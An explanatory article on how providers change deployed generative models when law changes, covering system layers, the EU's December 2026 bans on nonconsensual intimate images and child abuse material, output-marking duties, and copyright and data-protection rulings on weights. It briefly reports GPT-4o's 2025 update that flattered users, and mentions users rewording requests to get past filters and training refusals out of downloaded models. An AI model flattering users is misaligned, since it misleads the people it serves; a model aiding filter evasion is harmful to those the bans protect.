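# Updating deployed generative models when the law changes

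## Which parts of a deployed model can be changed after release?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, audio or video on request. To build one, a developer runs a very large collection of examples through the program and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program has learned the patterns in the examples. The weights then determine how the model responds, and they stay the same until somebody changes them. After the model is in use, a legislature can ban a kind of picture, a regulator can order a company to delete personal data, or a court can rule that a company used copyrighted work unlawfully. The company then has to adapt a product that people and other businesses already rely on.

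A product like ChatGPT or Claude combines a model with the instructions, filters, interface and account rules around it. Much of that surrounding material is ordinary software or plain text, which a company can often replace within hours, whereas the model's weights come from a long and expensive training run. How fast a provider can respond to a new law therefore depends a good deal on which part it has to change and whether the model still runs on the provider's own computers.

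### One request, step by step

Suppose a country bans realistic AI-generated pictures of election candidates in the month before a vote. A user there asks an image service for a photograph of a named candidate in handcuffs. The service is hosted, meaning the model runs on the provider's computers and the user reaches it over the internet.

Account and location checks come first. The provider usually knows whether users have logged in, whether they pay, and roughly where they are connecting from, and it can switch a feature off based on any of these. xAI did so in January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children generated by its chatbot Grok. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company limited image creation to paying subscribers, to keep anonymous users from abusing it, and blocked pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions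 where it's illegal". In the election example, a provider could turn off pictures of real people in one country for one month.

The request then goes to an input classifier, a separate model or program that labels requests as allowed or prohibited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on an image generator, describes two such checks. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before the image generator receives it, and a second model examines the text and any pictures the user uploaded. Either check can stop the request.

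The work needed to change a classifier depends on how the provider built it. Engineers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content so that it can tell them apart. They don't give it the policy itself, so when the policy changes they have to revise the examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative, in which a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in written steps before it answers) receives the written policy along with the content it has to label. To cover election candidates, the provider would add a paragraph to the policy.

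If the request passes, the system puts the provider's own instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it. The provider can edit this text like any other document and vary it from case to case. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of a user who may be trying to produce spam or malware. When a classifier detects this, the system can immediately add further instructions, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the response altogether.

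The weights then turn the instructions and the user's words into a picture. The provider can switch to another version of the model or train the current one further, for example with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. It can also make a small, targeted edit to the weights, or train a new model from scratch on different data. None of these changes works like deleting a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cleanly locate one training example inside the weights and remove it, because the weights have no such readable structure.

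The finished picture still has to pass an output classifier. In OpenAI's image service, the model that checked the inputs also checks the picture, and the system withholds it from the user if it breaks the policy. This check can catch requests whose wording seemed harmless, such as one that describes the candidate without naming them.

The last part is logging and review, which uses records of what users have done. A provider can change what reviewers look for and what happens to an account afterwards. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated analysis with human review and suspends some accounts that show a pattern. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, since some campaigns look harmful only in aggregate.

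Providers rarely publish how long such changes take. Going by the kind of work involved, and leaving out legal analysis and most of the testing, the rough times are these:

| Part of the system | Example of a change | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Account and location checks | Switch off pictures of real people in one country | Minutes to hours |
| Input and output classifiers | Add a paragraph to the policy that a reasoning model applies | Hours to days |
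| Input and output classifiers | Revise the examples and retrain a traditional classifier | Days to weeks |
| System instructions | Add a sentence telling the model to decline pictures of candidates | Minutes to hours |
| Weights | Return to an earlier version | About a day |
| Weights | Train the current version further | Weeks |
| Weights | Train a new model from scratch | Months |
| Logging and review | Add a category of misuse for reviewers to look for | Hours to days |

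One well-documented repair supports some of these figures. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched the new version for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This repair was easy because an acceptable earlier version was available. After a change in the law, every earlier version may also break the new rule.

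Further training takes longer. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks, each with a new round of training on top of the original. Those were routine product updates, and a company in a hurry could presumably move faster. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of its two models from scratch took 2.1 million hours on an H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for AI work. With 2,000 such processors, that is about six weeks of continuous running. The developer must also prepare the data and test the result.

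### Downloaded weights and fixed versions

All of this applies only when the provider still runs the model. The two gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run them. The larger one is a file of about 61 gigabytes that works on a single high-end processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A downloaded copy comes without OpenAI's account checks, hosted filters or logs. Whoever runs it has to build those, and can also train it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI acknowledges that after release it cannot add safeguards to such copies or revoke access to them. Nor can it make anyone switch to a corrected version if it publishes one.

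EU legislators have taken some account of this difference. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act and, among other things, bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Under Recital 12, providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a web interface, could include following up and reporting misuse in their safeguards. When users get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, given circumstances such as open-source release.

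Older versions inside other companies' products can be only partly changed. Business customers often reach a model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Many of them do not want the model to change without warning, since a new version may answer differently and break something they have built. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model name therefore never change, and an updated version gets a new name. Anthropic can still update the systems around the weights, including the safety classifiers, while the customer keeps the same version. It can therefore apply a new rule about outputs to a fixed version quickly by updating the classifiers, but if a rule requires different weights, the customer has to move to another version.

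Providers also promise customers notice before forcing that move. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum of six months for generally available models and three months for image generators. If "safety or compliance concerns" require a faster retirement, OpenAI gives as much notice as is reasonably possible. A new law would presumably count as a compliance concern. Without such a concern, old weights can stay in service for a long time. A version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024, five days after the AI Act entered into force, remains available to API customers until 14 January 2027. Customers who have trained their own variants of an OpenAI model lose them on the same day as the base model.

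### Three kinds of legal rule

Which of these parts a provider has to change depends on what the law is about. Some rules, such as the imaginary ban on pictures of candidates and the EU ban on intimate images, prohibit certain outputs. A provider can work towards compliance with such a rule at almost any point in the system. Recital 12 lists measures that safeguards "could include", without prescribing a particular one: data cleaning, refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on complaints.

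Other rules require companies to delete training data or stored content. The best-known example is Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. An engineer can delete an uploaded photograph or a chat record much as they would delete a record from any other database. If the photograph was also used to train the model, it has had some influence on the weights, and lawyers and researchers still dispute how far the right covers that influence.

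A third group of rules adds a duty, such as marking outputs as AI-generated. The provider complies by adding a step to the process rather than blocking or deleting anything. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its pictures in an industry format called C2PA, and also embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A provider can attach such a record to a finished file without changing the model's weights. For a downloaded model, the person running the copy would have to attach it.

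The difference between the first two groups corresponds to the technical distinction between suppression and removal. Suppression prevents certain content from appearing in outputs, whatever the weights contain, while removal eliminates the influence of particular training data from the weights. Removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model can produce content it was never trained on.

An image generator may still draw a cartoon character after it is retrained without copyrighted pictures of that character. Bogen and colleagues discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a work. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet given the prompt "Mickey Mouse" it drew a recognisable one. It had learned from people's holiday photographs, some of which showed him at Disney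 World. Removing those photographs as well would not guarantee that the model could no longer draw him. A user can describe a mouse with round black ears, white gloves and red shorts, and a model that has learned about mice, gloves and shorts from other pictures may well put them together. Bogen and colleagues say that retraining without copyrighted images of Spiderman might likewise make a lookalike less likely, but cannot guarantee that none will appear.

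A provider can also suppress an output without removing anything from the model. An output classifier can block every picture of Mickey that it recognises while the weights stay unchanged. But to recognise him, the classifier must itself contain information about what he looks like, so a provider that had somehow removed that information from the model might still need to keep it elsewhere in the system.

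### From a new rule to a working fix

The times given earlier cover only the engineering. Lawyers first have to interpret the rule. In the election example, they must settle who counts as a candidate, how realistic a picture has to be to be covered, whether satire is exempt, and whether the ban depends on the user's location or the candidate's. If the statute leaves any of these questions open, the provider has to choose an interpretation before a court has ruled on it.

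Someone then turns that reading into a written policy, with definitions and borderline examples precise enough for a reviewer or a classifier to apply. At this stage, Anthropic brings in outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety, and tests difficult prompts to see where its policies fall short. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic found through this work that Claude might give outdated voting information, so it added a banner to the interface that pointed users to an authoritative source.

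Engineers then choose which part of the system to change and make the change. They may well do this twice, adding a location block on the first day and a more exact classifier some weeks later.

Tests have to measure both how often a safeguard misses prohibited outputs and how often it stops lawful requests or outputs by mistake, which is called a false block. For its image generator, OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke prohibited pictures, then counted how often the system produced something harmless, blocked the result, or let a prohibited picture through. To count false blocks, a provider also needs lawful requests that resemble the forbidden ones, such as a request for a picture of an invented politician. Existing tests can miss a new problem, as the GPT-4o episode showed. OpenAI had run its usual automated evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and compared versions on a small number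 of users. The results looked good, apart from some testers' remark that the model felt slightly off, because no test in the release process measured flattery. Similarly, tests written before a law was passed probably won't cover what it newly forbids.

Providers can release an update gradually, by country or by share of users, and they start monitoring it immediately. Staff review complaints, what the classifiers block, and how people get around the classifiers. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies than it intends to keep and adjusts them as it learns what the real risks are. A provider facing a legal deadline could do the same, but it would wrongly block more requests in the first weeks.

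## What did the EU rules of 2 December 2026 require of systems already in use?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A grace period also ended that day for providers whose older systems did not yet mark their outputs as AI-generated.

The EU adopted the ban quickly. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package of changes to the AI Act that contained no such ban. The outcry over Grok followed in January. By April the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had welcomed a plan to add a ban, but asked legislators to draft it so that it would spare legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text on 7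 May 2026. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The EU published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, it entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

Providers had almost seven months to comply if they began work when the negotiators agreed, or 131 days if they waited for the published text. By the rough estimates given earlier, 131 days is ample for new filters and enough for one or two rounds of further training at OpenAI's usual pace, but tight for building a new model from scratch.

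The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, but *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of Parliament thought Belgium, Austria and Croatia were not ready to enforce it.

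### What the two prohibitions cover

The European Parliament and Council added the bans to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, the Act's list of forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular creation or alteration, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not enough.

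The ban's scope depends largely on the word "realistic", which Recital 12 explains. (Recitals precede the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles.) The word refers to the person, not the setting, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a real politician on the Moon but not a cartoon of her. It also doesn't cover a lifelike picture in which the intimate parts are covered, unless the picture shows sexual activity. Point (ba) would therefore not apply to most of the bikini pictures of real people that xAI blocked in January, though other laws may still forbid them.

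Article 5(1b) does not apply when an AI system only brightens an existing intimate picture, changes its background or adds a caption, provided the edit doesn't expose more of the body or alter the nature of any sexual activity. It applies to any edit that does either, even if the original was already explicit.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It applies regardless of consent and includes wholly synthetic material, and the exclusion for harmless edits does not apply. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from an international association of reporting hotlines, stresses that this is not a blanket ban on image generators. There is an exception where national law provides a defence. Recital 13 gives the examples of police work and tests in which people try to make a system produce the material to check its safeguards. A provider therefore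 needs to know the law of the country it tests in before it can safely run such tests.

### The test for providers

Many lawful image models could produce a realistic nude without safeguards. Recital 12 acknowledges this, and the ban is not meant to stop providers from developing the technical capability. Article 5(1a) therefore limits the ban on supplying systems to two cases.

One kind of system the rules cover is a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A company that calls its product a photo editor but advertises it with before-and-after pictures of undressed women would have trouble denying that purpose.

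In the other case, the provider had no such purpose, but the system produces the material anyway. This breaks the ban only if three conditions all hold.

The outcome has to be "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", given the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or the functions it offers users. Training on large numbers of nude photographs or offering a button for changing the clothes in an uploaded picture would make the outcome more foreseeable. Neither the article nor the recital defines "reproducible", but the term presumably covers a prompt that works one time in three and excludes a picture that appears once in a million attempts.

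The outcome must also be possible without "significant technical modification". Typing a cleverly worded request doesn't modify the model at all, while retraining it on one's own pictures probably is a significant modification. A court could rule either way on cases in between, such as downloading a small add-on file that somebody else has trained and loading it alongside the model, which takes the user a minute but changes how the model behaves.

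The final condition is that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that people observe or report. Providers of systems already in use can do most about this condition, because they can comply by improving the safeguards around the model without making the model less capable.

### Which safeguards are enough?

The table matches the eight optional safeguards in Recital 12 to the parts of a system described earlier. It also shows whether a provider could plausibly have introduced each safeguard for an existing model between July and December, and what happens to that safeguard when somebody downloads the model.

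| Safeguard in Recital 12 | Part of the system | Feasible by December for an existing model? | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Training data | Hardly, as it means training a new model | Stays in effect, unless someone trains the model on other data |
| Refusal training | Weights | Yes | Stays in effect until someone trains it away |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Instructions and output checks | Yes | Only if the person running the copy keeps or adds them |
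| Guardrails on prompts | Input checks | Yes | Same |
| Classification and filtering | Input and output classifiers | Yes | Same |
| Usage restrictions | Accounts and features | Yes | Mostly licence terms, which the developer cannot enforce technically |
| Abuse detection | Logging and review | Yes | Absent, as the developer sees no logs |
| Procedures for acting on complaints | Review | Yes | The developer can receive complaints but cannot change the copy |

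Under the recital, safeguards have to be reasonable for the specific system, so a provider can't simply pick one item and stop. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. The provider therefore needs evidence that they work. It also has to keep up with its competitors, because a filter that matched the state of the art in December 2026 may fall behind it a year later.

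The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Neither sets a numerical threshold. If a provider's filter stops 99.9% of ten million attempts a year, the provider can argue that this is a sufficient reduction, but an authority can reply that 10,000 pictures got through.

The provider must plan for reasonably foreseeable ways that users could get around the safeguards without significant technical modification, such as rewording a refused request. It must also be able to correct misuse that comes to light later. A system with a good filter on 2 December could fail the test in March if users had found a way past the filter, people had reported this, and the provider had no means of responding.

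In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission says it published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply, and that anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027. They explain how the bans work and add to existing guidelines on the AI Act's other prohibited practices. The Commission describes those existing guidelines as non-binding and says authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice. If the new ones have the same status, following them will give a provider a good argument that it complies with the law but won't guarantee that the Court agrees.

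### The narrower rule for deployers

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a clothes shop that shows customers how a dress would look on them. For deployers, the European Parliament and Council prohibited only use "for the purpose" of making the material. The shop can keep using its software to show dresses even if the software lacks the safeguards its provider should have built in. If the software accidentally produces a nude picture of a customer, the shop has not broken this ban. An employee who deliberately used the software to make a nude picture of a colleague would be using it for the forbidden purpose, even if the system was lawful and the employee had to trick its filter.

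Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That seems too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 amendments did not change that definition. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would more likely be liable under criminal law, which Recital 15 leaves unchanged.

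### Three invented systems

Some websites offer to remove the clothes from any photograph. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes one that requires only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and the first few pictures are free. The rules apply to such a site because of its intended purpose, so a better filter would not help unless it stopped the site from doing what it advertises. Under the recital, the provider would have to withdraw the service from the EU or rebuild it to collect reliable proof that the person in the picture has consented. The uploader's email address is not proof of that consent.

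The legal requirement is clear, but many operators have evidently not acted on it. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found most of the biggest nudifier sites still reachable from at least two EU countries on 2 December, and could not verify their safeguards. The ban also covers foreign providers that supply the EU market, but authorities have to find them first. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found pages on 22 of them that linked to nudifiers beside the politician's biography or portrait. They write that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites. The Commission has meanwhile asked Google, Apple and Meta, through which users find the apps, what they are doing to limit access.

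The second system is a general image editor that runs on its provider's computers. People use it to remove tourists from holiday photographs or change the colour of a wall. A user uploads a picture of a clothed colleague and asks the editor to undress her. The provider never intended this use, but anyone who offers an editor for photographs of people can foresee it. If the request works repeatedly, the outcome is reproducible, and the user has not modified the system. Whether the editor complies with the rules then depends on its safeguards.

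In the 131 days the provider could have added a rule to its input classifier, checked finished pictures for nudity, given the model further refusal training and set up a complaints form. A classifier that checks only the finished picture cannot determine whether the person exists or has consented, or whether the uploaded photograph was already explicit. To apply the exclusion for harmless edits, the provider would therefore have to compare the picture before and after editing. The easy solution is to block all realistic nudity, but this also blocks pictures of invented people, consenting adults and some medical illustrations. The regulation permits those pictures but does not require a provider to offer them.

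The third system is an image model that anyone can download. A file of weights alone may not be an "AI system", because under Recital 97 of the original AI Act a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. But Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so the legislators evidently expected some downloads to count as systems.

A developer that offers its model for download has fewer safeguards to choose from. It can clean the training data and teach the model to refuse. It can also include a filter in the download, but if a user can switch the filter off by deleting one line of code, the developer would have to argue that this is a significant technical modification, which is not very convincing. The developer has a much better case if the model produces intimate images only after somebody has retrained it on thousands of them.

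Correcting an open-weight model is harder still, even with the recital's allowance for such releases. The developer could publish a safer version, remove the old files from its own page and ask hosting sites to delete modified copies, but the copies on users' computers would remain. Lawyers may also dispute whether the ban covers a file released before 2 December. But a company that builds an undressing app on the downloaded model supplies that app under its own name, so it is the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose. In their October brief, Shultz and colleagues wanted the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. On paper, the ban already covers much of that misuse through the rules for app providers and deployers, but it offers no technical means of stopping someone who runs a modified copy at home.

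### The duty to mark outputs

The other deadline concerned Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. The duty does not apply to systems that only help with standard editing or that do not substantially change the user's material.

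This duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems that reached the market on or after that date had to comply immediately. The European Parliament and Council gave providers of older systems until 2 December, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". The ban applied to old and new systems from a single date. The fines for missing marks are also lower, at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

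Most providers of image generators could meet the duty as OpenAI already does, with an attached record of origin and an invisible watermark. Using both makes sense because a screenshot loses the attached record. Providers can also do this for old versions of a model, including those that business customers have built on. Text is harder to mark because a plain paragraph has no file to carry a record. The usual text watermark slightly favours certain words as the system writes, so the provider has to change how the system selects words but not the model's weights.

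PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* distinguishes two duties. Providers must add machine-readable marks, while deployers must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake or at certain AI-generated publications on matters of public interest. News reports often call the provider's duty a labelling duty, as Stanciuc does, which confuses it with the deployer's. The Commission's free icons, which publishers may put on AI-made material, help deployers meet their duty. The four extra months applied only to the provider's marks.

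Compliance is also much easier to check for the marking duty than for the ban. Every output within the duty's scope needs a mark, so a provider can generate a few thousand ordinary pictures, crop and compress them, and count how many its detector still recognises. To test its safeguards against intimate images, the provider has to invent the requests a determined user might try.

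## Does the law ask for different outputs or for different weights?

The EU's ban on intimate images and its marking duty concern what a system produces, so a provider can comply with them without knowing exactly what its weights contain. Copyright and data protection law also apply to what a company holds. If a company copies 10,000 films onto a server without permission, it infringes copyright even if nobody watches them. Courts now have to decide whether weights can hold a copy in the same way, and their answer determines which technical fix is enough.

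Suppose a model can output a protected song lyric. If the law forbids only the output, the provider can add a filter that blocks the lyric. If the weights are an unlawful copy, the filter doesn't help, because the copy is still on the server. The provider then has to change the weights until nobody can extract the lyric from them, buy a licence, or stop using the model.

A rule may also depend on how a company made the weights. If a regulator orders a company to destroy every model it trained on unlawfully collected data, the order applies even if no one can recover that data from the models. To keep a product on the market, the company has to train a new model without that data.

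### Can weights be a copy of a song?

Most of what a model learns is too general to count as a copy of anything. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Grimmelmann (2024) says a model has "memorised" a piece of training data only when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Memorisation happens during training, but whether users ever see the memorised text depends on the design of the whole system, including its filters. Grimmelmann argues that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under copyright law, so a filter would change what users see without changing the legal status of the weights.

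The Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT repeated large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of the model and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law.

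On 31 July 2026 the same chamber applied this reasoning to music. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose program turns short text prompts into songs, over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Conventus Law reports that Suno had trained the program on millions of recordings from YouTube, bypassing a technical block on downloads. GEMA gave the program only the lyrics, the title and a style, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. When the output contained the original melody, the court reasoned that the melody must have come from the model, because a composer could set the same words to entirely different music.

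Suno objected that its weights held only learned patterns and did not have room for even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim concerned only six songs, and that models are more likely to memorise works that appear often in their training data. The court also found it irrelevant that the weights contained no exact recording. It compared them to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners don't notice, and to a type of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered.

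GEMA entered some prompts as many as 176 times. Suno saw this as provocation, but it is fairly good evidence of memorisation, since a program that had not memorised a particular melody would be unlikely to produce it in 176 attempts. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary user would ever hear the song. The court rejected GEMA's claim under the right to make works available on demand, because users who have to try so often can't get the song when they choose, but GEMA won under a broader right of communication to the public. The court held that by offering the model, Suno kept the memorised works ready for retrieval, whether or not anybody retrieved them.

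### Why did the English High Court decide differently?

On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich judgment, the English High Court ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability for using its pictures without permission. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty abandoned its claim about training because, by the time of the trial, it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about outputs. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, so suppression had already achieved what Getty wanted from that claim.

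The remaining copyright claim concerned the weights. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes Getty's argument that the weights met this test. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it, holding that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

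The English and German courts disagree less than the results suggest. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because Stability had copied its photographs to make them, but it did not try to prove that the weights contained the photographs. GEMA showed that the models output particular lyrics and melodies. If someone proved in an English court that a model could output a whole lyric, the ruling on Stable Diffusion would not prevent the judge from finding that this model stored a work.

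The High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that the appeal had a real prospect of success, that reasonable lawyers could differ on the point, and that no court had considered it before. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins with the argument it used at trial, neither a filter nor a targeted edit to the weights would be enough, since neither changes how Stability made the model. Stability would have to get a licence, make a new model, or keep the old one out of the UK.

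### What American and EU courts have left open

American courts have not settled whether a model's weights are a copy of a work, although more than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI companies of infringing copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect judges to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this approach unsatisfactory as policy but think it is the most likely outcome under current law.

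Under such a test, the result would depend largely on whether judges looked at the model alone or at the whole system. If a hosted service has a filter that blocks the text of a novel, the provider can argue that extracting the novel is no longer straightforward. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on this argument, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

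Filters have helped one provider in an American court. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the models on books was fair use, an American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the user and the model to keep infringing text from reaching users, and that the authors would have had a different case if users had seen such text. The Munich court relied on this difference when it applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected the fair use defence. It left open whether the weights contained copies under American law.

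The Court of Justice could settle this question for all EU member states, but it may not do so in its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian news site operator Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a court near Budapest asked the Court of Justice about both training and the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court before it rules, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

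In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses training and the trained model anyway, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar regards training on protected works as generally lawful. The basis is the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out.

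In the Suno case, the Munich court interpreted that exception more narrowly, holding that it covers copies made while assembling the training data but not works that remain in the weights. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. If a German court followed this reasoning, many providers could not lawfully train a model on protected works without a licence.

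AFP's *IA* (2026) expects the Court of Justice to rule within about six months of the opinion. The judges usually follow the Advocate General but don't have to. If they declare the training questions inadmissible, the disagreement over weights will remain until another national court refers a suitable case.

Szpunar wants the Court to answer the part of the case that is about outputs. Gemini can retrieve news articles from the web while it prepares an answer. He thinks this may infringe publishers' rights if Gemini gets round a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows the article's form of expression so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Google could fix either problem by changing what Gemini retrieves and how it uses the text, without altering the weights.

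Like Company's own example probably does not meet the test. Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton mentioned a 25-metre pool and worried critics, neither of which was in the article.

### What the Munich judgments require

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. A good filter could stop the model from outputting the lyrics, but they would still be stored. OpenAI could presumably comply with the wording on storage by moving the model to servers outside Germany, but the lyrics would still be in the weights, and other EU countries apply the same copyright directive. The Suno judgment leaves providers fewer options because it separately forbids storing the works in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public there, and reproducing the works in outputs.

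According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a model but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The firm suggests combining output restrictions, filters, licences, and retraining for future versions. Restrictions and filters alone would not satisfy a ban on storage, so a licence may be the practical answer for models already in use. GEMA would probably accept one, since the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that GEMA wants licence fees for training, for outputs and for what users do with those outputs.

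Replacing the model may not end the dispute either. The Suno case concerned versions 3.5 and 4, and the court left open until the enforcement stage whether its injunction covers later versions. A new version that still produces the six melodies would be an obvious target for enforcement. Neither Munich judgment is final. Hogan Lovells lists the OpenAI case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Conventus Law considered an appeal by Suno likely.

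Output filters can make memorisation harder for claimants to prove. GEMA could prove it because the programs produced recognisable lyrics and melodies. If a provider's filter catches every such output, the works may still be in the weights, but an outsider can no longer show this by typing prompts. A claimant would then need a court to order access to the unfiltered model.

### Do weights contain personal data?

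Data protection authorities face a similar question when people ask for their data to be erased. Machine learning researchers often assume that the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models as well as training examples. But erasing an entire model after one request would also destroy what it had learned from everyone else's data, and Bogen and colleagues regard requiring this as an extreme reading of the article. A company could collect many requests and retrain once for all of them, but new requests would keep arriving.

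Hamburg's data protection authority gave a much easier answer in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into mathematical relationships. On this view, people can exercise their rights over what users type in and what the system outputs, but not over the model itself. A company would delete a person's records from its databases, suppress outputs about that person where necessary, and leave the weights unchanged.

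The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, did not accept this as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, requires a case-by-case assessment. A model that a company trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that somebody obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

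A filter can reduce the risk from queries, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and examines them. So a provider should find it easier to argue that a model is anonymous if it hosts the model than if it releases the same weights. The provider also needs evidence. Under the Opinion, an authority can examine the provider's documentation and tests and, if these don't show that the model is anonymous, conclude that the provider has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

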